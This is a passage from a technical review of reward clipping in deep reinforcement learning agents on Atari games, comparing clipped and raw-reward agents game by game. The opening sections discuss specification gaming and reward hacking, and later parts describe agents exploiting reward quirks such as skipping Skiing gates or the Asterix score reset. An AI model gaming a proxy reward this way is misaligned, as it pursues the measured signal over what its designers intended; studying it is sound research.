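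Researchers sometimes create such a gap on purpose to study safety. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) give each of their small test environments a performance function hidden from the agent. When this function differs from the reward the agent receives, they call this a specification problem. DQN's set-up has the same structure, with the raw score as the performance function, although DeepMind used that score to choose which snapshot of the network to keep.

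Krakovna and colleagues allow that exploiting a loophole is a sign of success when Atari games serve as a benchmark, because the aim is then to find out whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it is given. DQN is hard to judge this way because its benchmark results measure the raw score, which was not the objective it was given. An agent could score low on Ms. Pac-Man and still be very good at maximising clipped rewards.

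Misspecification is the safer term for clipping in games like Ms. Pac-Man. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses it whenever a substitute reward fails to preserve the true order of preference, and plans A and B show that clipping fails to do so. The survey reserves "reward hacking" for cases in which optimisation makes the true result worse. Krakovna and colleagues define "specification gaming" more broadly, so that term is reasonable if an agent earns a high clipped return by passing up points it could have had.

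Testing whether clipping makes a particular agent leave ghosts alone requires both its clipped return and its raw score. If clipping is the cause, the agent should have a higher clipped return than one that hunts ghosts. If the agent simply hasn't learned to play well, both numbers should be low. DQN's published game results include only raw scores, so they can't show which explanation is right.

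## Double DQN trained with and without clipping

In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues studied how clipping changes an agent's play by comparing two versions of Double DQN on 57 Atari games, one trained on clipped rewards and the other on raw rewards with Pop-Art. They noted that earlier papers on DQN's variants had not discussed how clipping affects scores or behaviour.

The Pop-Art agent scored far more than the clipped agent in Ms. Pac-Man, where it hunted ghosts, but far less in Time Pilot, where it went for the most valuable target. Over all 57 games, the two agents performed about equally well, although their scores on individual games often differed widely.

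### How the comparison worked

Double DQN corrects a bias in DQN's learning target, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, explained. DQN's target uses the highest estimated action value in the next situation. All the estimates contain errors, and the highest one is likely to be too high. If 18 actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.9 on average. Double DQN chooses the action with its current network but takes that action's value from the older copy:

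y = r + γ Q_old(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′)

In Double DQN, an overestimate in one network does less harm unless the other network shares it. The rest of the agent, including the reward clipping, is the same as in DQN.

For the 2016 study, van Hasselt and colleagues also trained a version with raw rewards and no Pop-Art. Neither this version nor the Pop-Art agent used error clipping. The researchers expected that removing clipping would lower scores and that Pop-Art would recover much of the loss. But they published no game scores for the version without Pop-Art to support the first prediction.

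Training lasted 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play, with a discount factor of 0.99. Van Hasselt and colleagues then had the best-performing agent for each game play 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes, compared with five minutes in DQN's evaluation. To vary the episodes, the agent started each one with up to 30 actions that did nothing, then acted at random on 1% of steps.

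They did not measure the clipped agent's scores afresh. They took them, along with the scores for random play and the human tester, from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015). To compare the two agents across games, they calculated

100 × (Pop-Art score − clipped score) / |human score − random score|

which is the difference between the agents' human-normalised scores. A difference of +100% means that the Pop-Art agent's lead was as large as the human tester's lead over random play.

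### Ms. Pac-Man: the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent averaged 2,711 points and the Pop-Art agent averaged 4,964. The human tester scored 6,952 and random play scored 307, so the agents' human-normalised scores were 36% and 70%. Van Hasselt and colleagues credited the higher score to a change in play. They wrote that the clipped agent "does not care more about ghosts than pellets", while the Pop-Art agent "learns to actively hunt ghosts".

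Two years later, van Hasselt and Hessel made the stronger claim that clipped agents eat only pellets and never chase ghosts. They linked to one video of a clipped agent and another of a Pop-Art agent.

The 2016 description fits the incentives from clipped rewards, which still favor eating a ghost that is closer than the next pellet. Clipping alone does not explain the behavior described in 2018. The agent might, for example, have learned to avoid ghosts in general because they are deadly most of the time.

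Small errors in the network's estimates could also change which action an agent chooses. Wang and colleagues trained Double DQN on Seaquest and found that the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the values themselves averaged about 15. If the gaps in Ms. Pac-Man are similar, an error of well under 1% could decide whether the agent turns towards a ghost or a pellet. An agent might therefore eat pellets almost exclusively even if it has no reason to prefer them.

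Neither van Hasselt and colleagues nor van Hasselt and Hessel published a count of the ghosts each agent ate, which would show which description is more accurate. The clipped agent's score of 2,711 fits both. A maze contains about 1,700 points' worth of pellets and energy pills, so the agent could have reached that score by clearing one maze and about 60% of the next without eating any ghosts, or by clearing less and eating a few.

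The Pop-Art agent's lead was 2,252 points, less than the 3,000 points for catching all four ghosts on one energy pill. If both agents ate the same number of pellets, catching all four ghosts once per game would more than account for the difference, as would catching a single 200-point ghost 12 times. The Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts, but it collected far fewer than the 12,000 points they could provide in the first maze alone.

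In the 2016 paper, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, so the lowest-scoring ghost is worth four pellets. In the 2018 post, the values are 10 and 200, so that ghost is worth 20 pellets. The 2016 figures therefore understate the difference that clipping hides, but they don't affect the experiment, because the agents received their rewards from the emulator.

### Other clipped agents scored higher in Ms. Pac-Man

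Clipping does not prevent a high score in Ms. Pac-Man. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, every DQN variant before theirs clipped rewards, and Wang and colleagues published scores for several of these. One agent scored 6,284 using a dueling network, which estimates separately how good a situation is and how much better or worse each action would make it. Another scored 6,519, not far below the human tester, using prioritised replay, which trains more often on stored steps with large TD errors. Both beat the Pop-Art agent's 4,964.

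An agent that combined the two techniques scored only 3,327, and plain DQN scored 3,086. Clipped agents' scores in this game ranged from 2,711 to 6,519, with the Pop-Art agent's score in the middle.

Wang and colleagues did not describe how their agents played Ms. Pac-Man. Without ghosts or fruit, an agent would have to clear almost four mazes to score 6,519, as the best clipped agent did, so that agent may well have eaten some ghosts. Other changes to Double DQN that left clipping in place raised the score by at least as much as the 2,252 points gained with Pop-Art. The main evidence that clipping changed the agent's play is therefore what van Hasselt and colleagues saw the agents do, and the scores are weaker support.

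### Time Pilot: the clipped agent ignored the mothership and won

In Time Pilot, the player shoots enemies and can move to the next level by destroying a mothership. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported that the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned it many points at once. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. The clipped agent scored 8,339 and the Pop-Art agent scored 4,870, though a human observer might well judge the Pop-Art agent to be the better player. The human tester scored 5,229 and random play scored 3,568.

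Each agent's choice of target suits the rewards it trained on. With clipping, destroying the mothership earns the same +1 as destroying an ordinary enemy, so the mothership is worth shooting only if it is just as easy to hit. Its raw reward is larger, so an agent trained without clipping can gain by going out of its way to shoot it.

Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed the Pop-Art agent's lower score to its short horizon. They called both agents "fairly myopic" because a discount factor of 0.99 makes an agent optimise only for rewards in the next dozen seconds or so. Episodes could last 30 minutes, and over that time the clipped agent's "safer and more homogeneous strategy" earned more points.

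A discount factor of 0.99 gives the agent a very short horizon compared with a 30-minute episode of 27,000 steps. The agent takes 15 steps per second, so a reward 12 seconds away has 16% of its full weight, and a reward one minute away has about 0.01%. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers told van Hasselt and colleagues that 0.99 is a high discount factor and does not seem myopic, but it is high only per step.

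Since both agents used the same discount factor, the short horizon can't explain the difference between them unless it harms an agent with raw rewards more. There is a good reason why it might. Suppose an agent can earn 100 points every second for as long as it survives, or it can attack a dangerous target, earn 1,000 points immediately and then die. (These numbers are invented for the example.) Discounted at 0.99 per step, the steady income is worth

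100 × 0.99¹⁵ / (1 − 0.99¹⁵) ≈ 615 points

so an agent with raw rewards should take the 1,000 points and die. Ten minutes of steady play would have earned 60,000. With clipping, the steady income is worth about 6.1 and the dangerous target is worth 1, so the agent should stay alive. A clipped agent is just as short-sighted, but no single reward can outweigh more than a few seconds of regular scoring. In a game where survival matters, this caution can raise the raw score.

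The same reasoning explains why raw rewards could help in Ms. Pac-Man and hurt in Time Pilot. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent gets points as soon as it eats a ghost, and if it survives the chase, the uneaten pellets are still there. In Time Pilot, destroying the mothership moves the agent to another level, which changes the rest of the game.

Van Hasselt and colleagues did not test their explanation. A simple test would be to retrain both agents with a discount factor closer to 1. If the short horizon explains the gap, the Pop-Art agent should catch up. Another reviewer suggested tuning the discount factor, though without mentioning Time Pilot. Knowing how long each agent survived would also help, but van Hasselt and colleagues did not report it.

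Wang and colleagues list plain DQN's Time Pilot score as 4,870.0, exactly the score that van Hasselt and colleagues give for their Pop-Art agent. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. In van Hasselt and colleagues' chart of all 57 games, Time Pilot sits where a score of 4,870 would put it, and they write that the clipped agent's strategy earns more. The clipped agent's lead is therefore probably real, even if the exact score is wrong.

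### Large gains and losses in other games

In 15 of the 57 games, the two agents' human-normalised scores differed by more than 100 percentage points. The Pop-Art agent scored higher in seven of these and lower in eight. The table lists some of the largest and most informative differences, and the kind of evidence available about how the agents played.

| Game | Random play | Clipped | Pop-Art | Difference | Evidence about play |
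|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 | +1,920% | Scores only |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 | +440% | Video, no written description |
| Venture | 0 | 98 | 1,172 | +90% | Scores only |
| Frostbite | 65 | 1,683 | 3,470 | +42% | Scores only |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 | +34% | Written description and video |
| Q*bert | 164 | 15,089 | 5,237 | −74% | Scores only |
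| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 7,492 | 483 | −167% | Scores only |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 | −209% | Written description |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 | −621% | Scores only |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 | −1,436% | Scores only |

Van Hasselt and colleagues described play in writing only for Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot. They submitted videos with the paper, and one reviewer singled out Centipede as convincing. For most other games, any account of what the agents did differently is a guess based on the scores. The Pop-Art agent may have scored more in Gopher because it went after more valuable targets, or it may have learned to play the same way more skillfully.

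Wang and colleagues' results for other clipped agents help show whether clipping held Double DQN back. If another clipped agent scores at least as high as the Pop-Art agent in a game, then either clipping was not the obstacle there or it could be overcome without raw rewards. In Gopher, the clipped agent with both a dueling network and prioritised replay scored 104,368, nearly twice as much as the Pop-Art agent. In Frostbite, three clipped agents scored between 4,380 and 7,413, all above the Pop-Art agent's 3,470.

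Atlantis is a similar case. The Pop-Art agent scored 340,076 and clipped Double DQN 106,056, a difference of +1,447%. But plain DQN, also with clipping, had scored 279,987. Wang and colleagues also list a score of 319,688 for clipped Double DQN when each episode began at a point taken from a human expert's game. Most of the apparent gain from removing clipping seems to come from an unusually low baseline score.

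In Tennis, clipped Double DQN scored −22.8, barely better than random play, while the Pop-Art agent scored 12.1. Plain DQN scored 12.2 with clipping, so clipping alone did not cause Double DQN's low score.

Centipede and Venture are better evidence that clipping itself was the obstacle, because Wang and colleagues' five clipped agents, which had different networks and training methods, all scored far below the Pop-Art agent. The best of them scored 7,688 in Centipede, less than a sixth of the Pop-Art agent's score. In Venture, the best scored 497, compared with the Pop-Art agent's 1,172. The evidence is still indirect, because none of the five used Pop-Art.

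### Why some unclipped scores collapsed

Van Hasselt and colleagues explained the Pop-Art agent's worse results in some games by saying, in general terms, that using raw rewards "changes the nature of the problem". This fits Time Pilot, where they saw the agent pursue a different target. It fits Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor less well, because the Pop-Art agent scored below random play in both. It also scored below random play in Chopper Command, with 775 against 811.

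Scores this low suggest that the agent failed to learn the game at all, since an agent that only put too much weight on large rewards should still do better than random play. Raw rewards reflect the game score more accurately than clipped ones, but this helps only if the agent can learn from them.

Such a failure could have happened because Pop-Art adapted badly to the rewards in these games, the learning rate was wrong, or training became unstable without error clipping. One reviewer asked for more analysis of the games with lower scores, but the published paper discusses the reasons only for Time Pilot.

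In Q*bert and Video Pinball, the Pop-Art agent scored well above random play, so it did learn something. It scored below all five clipped agents in both games, so the losses are not the result of one lucky baseline. In Q*bert, the lowest clipped score was 13,117, more than twice the Pop-Art agent's 5,237. The scores are consistent with either a change in strategy, as in Time Pilot, or poorer learning.

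### Totals over 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues reported that the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. In their score table, Pop-Art scored higher on 31 games and lower on 25, and both agents scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. If each of the other 56 games were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 25 would happen about half the time.

The median difference was +0.4%, from Pitfall!, where the clipped agent averaged −29.9 points and the Pop-Art agent −2.6. Neither agent learned to score in that game. The median is close to zero mostly because large gains in some games balanced large losses in others, so it doesn't show that the two agents performed alike on a typical game.

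The mean difference was +34%, but it depends heavily on a few games. Gopher alone contributes 1,920 percentage points to the sum across all 57 games, and the mean of the other 56 is almost exactly zero. Excluding only Video Pinball would raise the mean to about +60%.

The scale also works poorly for Video Pinball, where the human tester beat random play by only 1,411 points, according to the printed scores. Dividing the clipped agent's lead of 253,655 points by that margin gives a difference of almost −18,000%, which would lower the mean over all 57 games to about −256%. The reported mean of +34% comes out only if random play counts as zero in Video Pinball. Wang and colleagues evidently made the same substitution, because their human-normalised score of 1,754% for clipped Double DQN is its raw score divided by the human tester's. The substitution gives a more sensible result for this game,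 but the sign of the overall mean depends on it.

Even at face value, a gain of 34 percentage points is modest for this set of games. Wang and colleagues retrained clipped Double DQN with a limit on the overall size of the gradient and a larger hidden layer, and its mean human-normalised score rose by the same amount, from 307% to 341%. They found that most of this gain came from the gradient limit. When episodes began from points in a human expert's games, the retrained agent's mean was 30 percentage points lower than the original's. A technical adjustment or a change in the test can therefore shift the mean by as much as replacing clipping with Pop-Art did.

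These totals support van Hasselt and colleagues' main claim that an agent can perform about as well overall without clipping. They said they were not trying to set a new record. The totals do not show that training on raw rewards generally improves the raw score, and the results for individual games give good reason to doubt it.

### Other differences between the agents

The Pop-Art agent differed from the other agent in training without error clipping as well as without reward clipping. Error clipping reduces the influence of rare, large rewards, so removing it could explain some of the agent's pursuit of ghosts.

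The learning rate probably differed too. Van Hasselt and colleagues set it to 0.0001 after rough tuning, while the original Double DQN used DQN's settings, which included a rate of 0.00025. Because the clipped scores came from earlier work, they could not be sure that everything else was equal, as they could have been if they had trained and tested both agents side by side.

The paper also reports a single score per game for each agent, with no measure of how much that score would vary between training runs. Choosing the best-performing agent for each game adds to the uncertainty, because it credits high peaks in score and hides unstable learning. It would therefore favour whichever training method produced the larger swings.

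A cleaner experiment would train four agents, one for each combination of clipped or raw rewards with or without Pop-Art, and use the same error clipping in all of them. Van Hasselt and colleagues published scores only for clipped rewards without Pop-Art and raw rewards with it. A reviewer asked whether Pop-Art might work even better with clipped rewards and called this "definitely an important experiment". If clipped rewards with Pop-Art had produced the same gains in Centipede and Venture, Pop-Art's rescaling would explain them. If the gains had disappeared, the size of the raw rewards would be the more likely cause of the original gains.

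## Games in which the size of a reward carries the task

In Bowling and Skiing, only the size of a reward shows whether the player did well. Schaul and colleagues write that clipping makes both games "impossible to solve". The published scores support this better for Bowling than for Skiing, where Double DQN did worse with raw rewards than with clipped ones.

### Bowling: one pin counts as much as ten

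A game of ten-pin bowling has ten frames, and in each the player has up to two throws to knock down ten pins. Each pin is worth a point. Knocking down all ten in two throws is a spare, which also earns a bonus point for each pin the next throw knocks down.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect of clipping with a simplified version of Bowling that has only one throw. The best policy with raw rewards is to knock down all ten pins, but with clipped rewards every policy that hits at least one pin is equally good. An agent trained on clipped rewards may still learn to aim at the middle, because that is the surest way to hit something, but it gets no extra reward for knocking down more pins.

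In the full game, clipping can even discourage good play. Dann and Thangarajah note that points arrive about 100 screen frames after the player releases the ball, and that a spare delays them by about another 100. At four screen frames per step, each delay is 25 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a clipped reward is worth 0.78 after one delay and 0.61 after two, so the agent should slightly prefer to leave a pin standing. With raw rewards, nine pins are worth 7.0, and a spare is worth more as long as the next throw knocks down at least two pins.

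In the 2016 comparison of Double DQN with and without clipping, the clipped agent averaged 68 points in Bowling. The Pop-Art agent, which was trained on raw rewards, averaged 102, still well short of the human tester's 161. Random play scored 23.

Two later agents trained with clipped rewards did worse than either. Rainbow, which combines the main improvements to DQN, scored 30, and Ape-X DQN, which gathers experience from hundreds of copies of a game at once, scored 18. Both were far better than Double DQN at most games, but in Pohlen and colleagues' table they scored lower at this one than random play, which scored 35. An agent that knocked down one pin with every throw would score 20, so these scores are close to the result expected from the one-throw example. That could be a coincidence, since there is no record of the agents' throws to check.

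### What agents with human demonstrations show

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) describes DQfD, an agent that first trains on three to twelve recorded games of human play, then plays and learns by itself. Hester and colleagues wrote that clipping was the reason their human player beat DQN in many of the games where the human did better. Their example was Private Eye, where clipping gives DQN no reason to prefer an action worth 25,000 points to one worth 10.

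"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" used unclipped rewards, converted to a logarithmic scale, to train its agents. The scale keeps rewards in the right order but shrinks the differences between them, so a 25,000-point reward counts for about four times as much as a 10-point one.

Hester and colleagues' results suggest that clipping was not the main obstacle in Private Eye. They trained an agent called PDD DQN on the same logarithmic rewards but without demonstrations, and it averaged 154 points, while DQfD averaged 42,457. A third agent, which imitated the recordings and never learned from rewards, averaged 43,048. An agent can't learn to prefer a 25,000-point reward that it never finds, and Hester and colleagues count Private Eye among the hardest games to explore.

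Pohlen and colleagues combined demonstrations with raw rewards in an agent called Ape-X DQfD. The table compares its scores with the others.

| Agent | Rewards in training | Demonstrations | Bowling | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | Clipped | No | 68 | 130 |
| Rainbow | Clipped | No | 30 | 4,234 |
| Ape-X DQN | Clipped | No | 18 | 50 |
| Double DQN with Pop-Art | Raw | No | 102 | 287 |
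| PDD DQN | Logarithmic | No | 71 | 154 |
| DQfD | Logarithmic | Yes | 97 | 42,457 |
| Imitation only | None | Yes | 93 | 43,048 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Raw | Yes | 216 | 100,747 |
| Human tester | – | – | 161 | 69,571 |

In Private Eye, every agent trained with demonstrations scored above 40,000, while every agent trained without them scored below 5,000. Rainbow, which trained on clipped rewards, scored highest in the second group.

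The evidence from Bowling is less clear-cut. PDD DQN did about as well as clipped Double DQN, so removing clipping doesn't guarantee a better score. But Ape-X DQfD scored 216 points, well above the 149 points of the best game in its recordings, so it can't have reached that score by copying alone. It had to learn which throws were better, and the raw rewards contained that information.

Ape-X DQfD also used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 25-step delay reduces a reward's value by only about 2.5%. That removes most of the disadvantage of waiting for a spare's points. Neither Hester and colleagues nor Pohlen and colleagues trained a clipped agent on the same demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from not clipping the rewards.

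de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to such a test. They took A3C, a learning algorithm that normally clips rewards, and gave it raw rewards together with Pohlen and colleagues' method for compressing large values. They report that this improved A3C both with and without pre-training on human play. Their six games did not include Bowling, Skiing or Private Eye, and one of them was Pong, where clipping changes nothing and any gain must have another cause.

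### Skiing: missed gates may cost almost nothing

In Skiing, the player steers down a slope through gates marked by pairs of flags and tries to finish quickly. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for the emulator, the reward depends only on time, and penalties, such as those for missed gates, add seconds. The score is the total time as a negative number. It must be in hundredths of a second, because the human tester's score of −4,337 would mean a run of over an hour if it were in seconds.

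The agent loses about 7 points per step as time passes, and clipping changes this penalty to −1. This does little harm, because the penalty is still the same for every step and a faster run is still better.

Clipping could remove most of the penalty for missed gates, depending on how the game applies it. If each missed gate adds five seconds, missing ten subtracts 5,000 points. If the game applied the whole penalty at the finish, clipping would reduce it to −1, the same as the reward for a single ordinary step. An agent trained on clipped rewards would then do best to ski straight down and ignore the gates. If the clock instead added the penalty gradually, the agent would receive −1 many times, and clipping would remove much less of the penalty.

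There is little evidence on when Skiing gives its rewards. *rl-atari-skiing* (jaywalnut310, 2019), a programmer's notes on training an agent for the game, reports that almost all the reward comes at the end, while Schaul and colleagues describe large negative rewards on every step. Both descriptions could be accurate for a run that misses many gates.

In the 2016 comparison, clipped Double DQN averaged −9,022 and the Pop-Art agent −13,585, or about 90 and 136 seconds. Random play took 171 seconds and the human tester 43. The clipped agent therefore closed 63% of the gap between random play and the human, although clipping is supposed to make the game impossible. It was still 47 seconds slower than the human, which is about the penalty for missing nine gates at five seconds each.

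Raw rewards contain the full penalty, but the discount factor can hide it again. A 43-second run lasts about 650 steps. Seen from the top of the slope, a 500-point penalty at the finish is worth

500 × 0.99⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.7 points

which is a tenth of the cost of one step. An agent with this discount factor has almost no reason to steer through the early gates, with or without clipping. With Schaul and colleagues' usual discount factor of 0.997, the same penalty is worth about 71 points.

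Schaul and colleagues identified a problem that might explain why raw rewards made the Pop-Art agent do so much worse, rather than just failing to help. A new network's value estimates start near zero. In Skiing, with a discount factor of 0.99, the true value near the start of a run is about −670 with raw rewards and about −100 with clipped ones. Schaul and colleagues found that their unclipped agent could need 500 million frames before its average estimate was accurate. Double DQN trained for only 200 million. Pop-Art would not have fixed this automatically, because its rescaling doesn't change the estimates when they are measured in points.

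When Schaul and colleagues set the network's starting estimate to the average return from early play, their agent learned faster and passed human level on Skiing in under 2 billion frames. Agent57, an earlier DeepMind agent that also used unclipped rewards, needed 78 billion. An agent can solve Skiing with raw rewards, but it may also need a longer horizon and either a sensible starting estimate or a lot of training.

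### Asterix: a million-point penalty for doing well

Asterix has a six-digit score counter. When the player reaches 1,000,000 points, the counter returns to zero, and the emulator reports the change as a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues point out that the ideal policy is to stop scoring just before this happens.

An agent with clipped rewards receives −1 when the score resets, which it can make up with its next successful move, so it should keep scoring. If it then collects another 50,000 points, it finishes with a raw score of 50,000, although it played better than an agent that stopped at 900,000. An agent with raw rewards has a strong reason to stop scoring, at least once the reset is near. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted loss is about 10,900 points when the reset is 30 seconds away, but only 118 points when it is a minute away.

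The same clipping protects learning. An agent that expects +1 and receives −1 has an error of about 2, which is normal. With raw rewards, the error is around a million, and Schaul and colleagues say that such a rare outlier disrupts any agent.

Schaul and colleagues trained an agent that learned ten sets of values in one shared network, half of them from clipped rewards. When Pop-Art rescaled the targets, its scale jumped repeatedly and the agent's performance kept collapsing. Using clipped rewards for half of the values was evidently not enough to protect the shared network. With their own method, which bases the scale on all the data so far instead of recent targets, learning stayed stable.

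None of this affected the 2016 comparison, in which the clipped agent averaged 17,357 points and the Pop-Art agent 18,920. Later agents came much closer to the limit. In Pohlen and colleagues' results, clipped Rainbow averaged 428,200, and a version of Ape-X DQfD with a larger network and raw rewards averaged 418,434. Averages this high are hard to interpret, because an agent that regularly passed a million could end a game with any score from 0 to 999,999.

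### Progressive games: rewards that grow during play

Dann and Thangarajah studied games with progressive rewards, which tend to grow as play goes on. They expected these games to be hard for agents trained on raw rewards, because errors on the large late rewards can dominate training and spoil the agent's early play, so that it no longer reaches the later stages.

Exponential Pong tests this by multiplying each reward in ordinary Pong by 2ⁿ, where n is the player's current score. The first point is worth 1 and the last about a million. Two agents with unclipped rewards, one using Pop-Art and the other Pohlen and colleagues' compression method, essentially failed to learn the game.

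Clipping would turn Exponential Pong back into ordinary Pong, in which clipped Double DQN averaged 20.9 out of a possible 21. The best plan in both games is to win every point, so a clipped agent should do very well in Exponential Pong even though it would never receive the huge rewards. Dann and Thangarajah did not test a clipped agent on the game. Reward sizes vary enormously in Exponential Pong without changing what the agent should do, whereas in Bowling they vary much less but the agent can use them to learn how to throw.

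Dann and Thangarajah's solution, Spectral DQN, keeps the stability of clipping without discarding the size of rewards. It splits every reward into parts that each lie between −1 and 1, and learns a separate value for each part. A 10-point reward becomes 1, 1, 1 and 0.375, which add up to 10 when multiplied by weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A 1-point reward becomes 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first part is the clipped reward that DQN trains on, and the others account for the rest of the reward. Spectral DQN learned to beat the computer player comfortably in Exponential Pong.

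It also made much more progress than the other two agents in Ponglantis, the game that starts as Pong and continues as Atlantis. When Dann and Thangarajah reversed the order to put the large rewards first, all three agents improved steadily. Mixing large and small rewards was therefore less of a problem than having to earn the small ones first.

In Video Pinball, the player can raise a bonus multiplier that increases the points for each bumper hit until the ball is lost. A clipped agent gets +1 per hit whatever the multiplier, so it has no direct incentive to raise the multiplier. Yet in a 2016 comparison, clipped Double DQN scored more than five times as much in this game as the Pop-Art agent, which learned from unclipped rewards.

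Progressive rewards may help explain that gap. When Dann and Thangarajah made the Atlantis rewards in Ponglantis ten times smaller, Pop-Art still performed poorly, and it learned reliably only when they made them a hundred times smaller. They think it plausible that Pop-Art has the same trouble in standard Atari games. In their tests on six of these games, Spectral DQN clearly beat both other unclipped agents in Video Pinball, Bowling and Chopper Command. They caution that progressive rewards cannot be the only cause of its advantage over the compression method, because that method coped with a hundredfold jump in rewards, which is larger than any in a standard Atari game.

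Clipping also suits Video Pinball because an agent that learns to hit things often and keep the ball in play retains any multiplier it has built up, so it collects large rewards without aiming for them.

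## Later experiments in which clipped agents score as well or better

Between 2018 and 2023, four studies compared clipped and raw rewards on agents newer than Double DQN. In each study, clipped rewards produced the best overall score among agents that learned from only one kind of reward, though sometimes by a small margin. Some of the experiments also help separate the effect of keeping updates to a manageable size from the effect of changing the agent's goal.

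### One network for 57 games

The 2016 comparison did not separate the effects of clipping and Pop-Art, because only the raw-reward agent used Pop-Art. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues tested clipped and raw rewards, each with and without Pop-Art, though with a different agent and a harder task. They trained a single network to play all 57 Atari games, and it had to identify each game from the screen.

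Their agent, IMPALA, is an actor-critic agent, which means that its network has two kinds of output. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts the return. After an action, the agent compares the return G with the critic's prediction V(s) and changes the actor's weights in proportion to

(G − V(s)) ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability it had given to the action it took, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If the return was higher than predicted, the action becomes more likely. If all rewards become c times as large, so does this update, once the critic has caught up.

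In a shared network, the games with the largest returns therefore have the most influence on training. A 10% error in the critic's prediction could be 250 points in Crazy Climber and at most 1.5 in Bowling. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because both games share it. Clipping removes only part of the imbalance. Hessel and colleagues' version of Pop-Art kept a separate mean and standard deviation for each game, which brought the errors from all 57 games to a similar size.

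The table shows median human-normalised scores. With random starts, each test game begins after a random delay, and with human starts, it begins at a point taken from a human's game.

| Agent | Rewards in training | Random starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | Clipped | 59.7% | 28.5% |
| IMPALA | Raw | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | Clipped | 110.7% | 101.5% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | Raw | 107.0% | 93.7% |

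(The paper's text gives 101% instead of 107.0% for the raw-reward agent with Pop-Art.)

Without Pop-Art, clipping raised the median by 59 percentage points with random starts. With Pop-Art, it raised the median by less than 4 points with random starts and about 8 with human starts. Most of clipping's benefit in this experiment came from evening out the size of the updates, which Pop-Art did better. The small remaining difference is hard to attribute to scale, because Pop-Art adjusted for scale in both agents. It could reflect the changed rewards themselves or chance. Hessel and colleagues repeated their experiments three times on another benchmark but reported only one result for each Atari agent.

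Raw-reward IMPALA learned nothing on at least half of the games, even though an automatic search tuned its settings using 24 copies of the agent and learning rates from a thousandfold range. The search compared the copies by their human-normalised scores, capped at 100% per game, so the raw score affected the choice of settings even when the rewards were clipped.

Hessel and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that Pop-Art succeeded because its network had slightly more capacity, which came from having a separate value output for each game. A control agent with the same separate outputs but no rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, whether or not rewards were clipped.

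*IMPALA* (2018), which introduced the agent, first reported the 59.7% median. The shared network had a mean score of 176.9%, while networks trained separately for each game had a mean of 957.6%. The clipped agent's median is therefore modest in large part because learning 57 games at once is difficult.

Van Hasselt and Hessel summarised the experiment for a wider audience with a chart that left out one of the four agents, the clipped agent with Pop-Art, which had scored highest. A reader who looked only at the chart might conclude that removing clipping had raised the score from about 60% to about 100%, when the improvement came from Pop-Art. Their text mentions that the Pop-Art agent passed the human median with both clipped and unclipped rewards.

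### An agent with fewer Atari-specific choices

In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) asked how much agents depend on design choices that researchers had tuned for Atari. They started from A2C, an actor-critic agent that learns from 16 copies of a game in parallel, and replaced four of these choices. They used Pop-Art instead of clipping. The agent also adjusted its discount factor as it learned, chose how many frames each action would last, and processed the full colour screen with a network that had a form of memory.

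They then restored the original choices one at a time to see how much each mattered. They trained a separate agent for each of the 57 games and averaged eight runs per game, whereas the 2016 comparison had reported one score per agent and game.

For three of the choices, the more general replacement did about as well as the original or better. The exception was clipping, which "retained a significant edge" over Pop-Art. A third version, with raw rewards and no Pop-Art, did very poorly even with RMSProp and a limit on the overall size of the gradient. Hessel and colleagues published these results as learning curves of the median human-normalised score and did not quantify clipping's advantage.

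This comparison is cleaner than the one in 2016, where the two agents also differed in error clipping and probably in learning rate. The settings may still have suited a clipped agent slightly better, because the researchers chose the learning rate and some other settings on an early version of the agent without any of the new components, then checked that they remained reasonable as they added more.

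In several games, including Centipede, the Pop-Art agent still scored much higher, while the clipped agent was stuck with a poor strategy. Centipede had also shown one of the largest gains from Pop-Art with Double DQN. Getting the same result with a very different learning algorithm, over eight runs, makes it much more likely that clipping is the obstacle in that game.

Hessel and colleagues concluded that clipping might do more than control the scale of rewards. They suggested that counting rewards is a very good heuristic in many Atari games, and that the behaviour it encourages might also make learning easier. They did not test either idea separately.

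They also tried their system on 28 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, without retuning it. The agent with the four general components did much better on average than the agent with all the usual Atari choices. It did at least as well on each of the ten tasks where the two differed most.

This result is weak evidence about the effect of clipping, because rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1. Clipping, which Hessel and colleagues describe as limiting rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, would leave them unchanged. Pop-Art may still have helped, since it rescales returns and not just individual rewards, but the other three components may have helped too. The experiment is evidence against carrying over the whole set of Atari choices to new tasks.

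### Clipping in an agent that already handled scale

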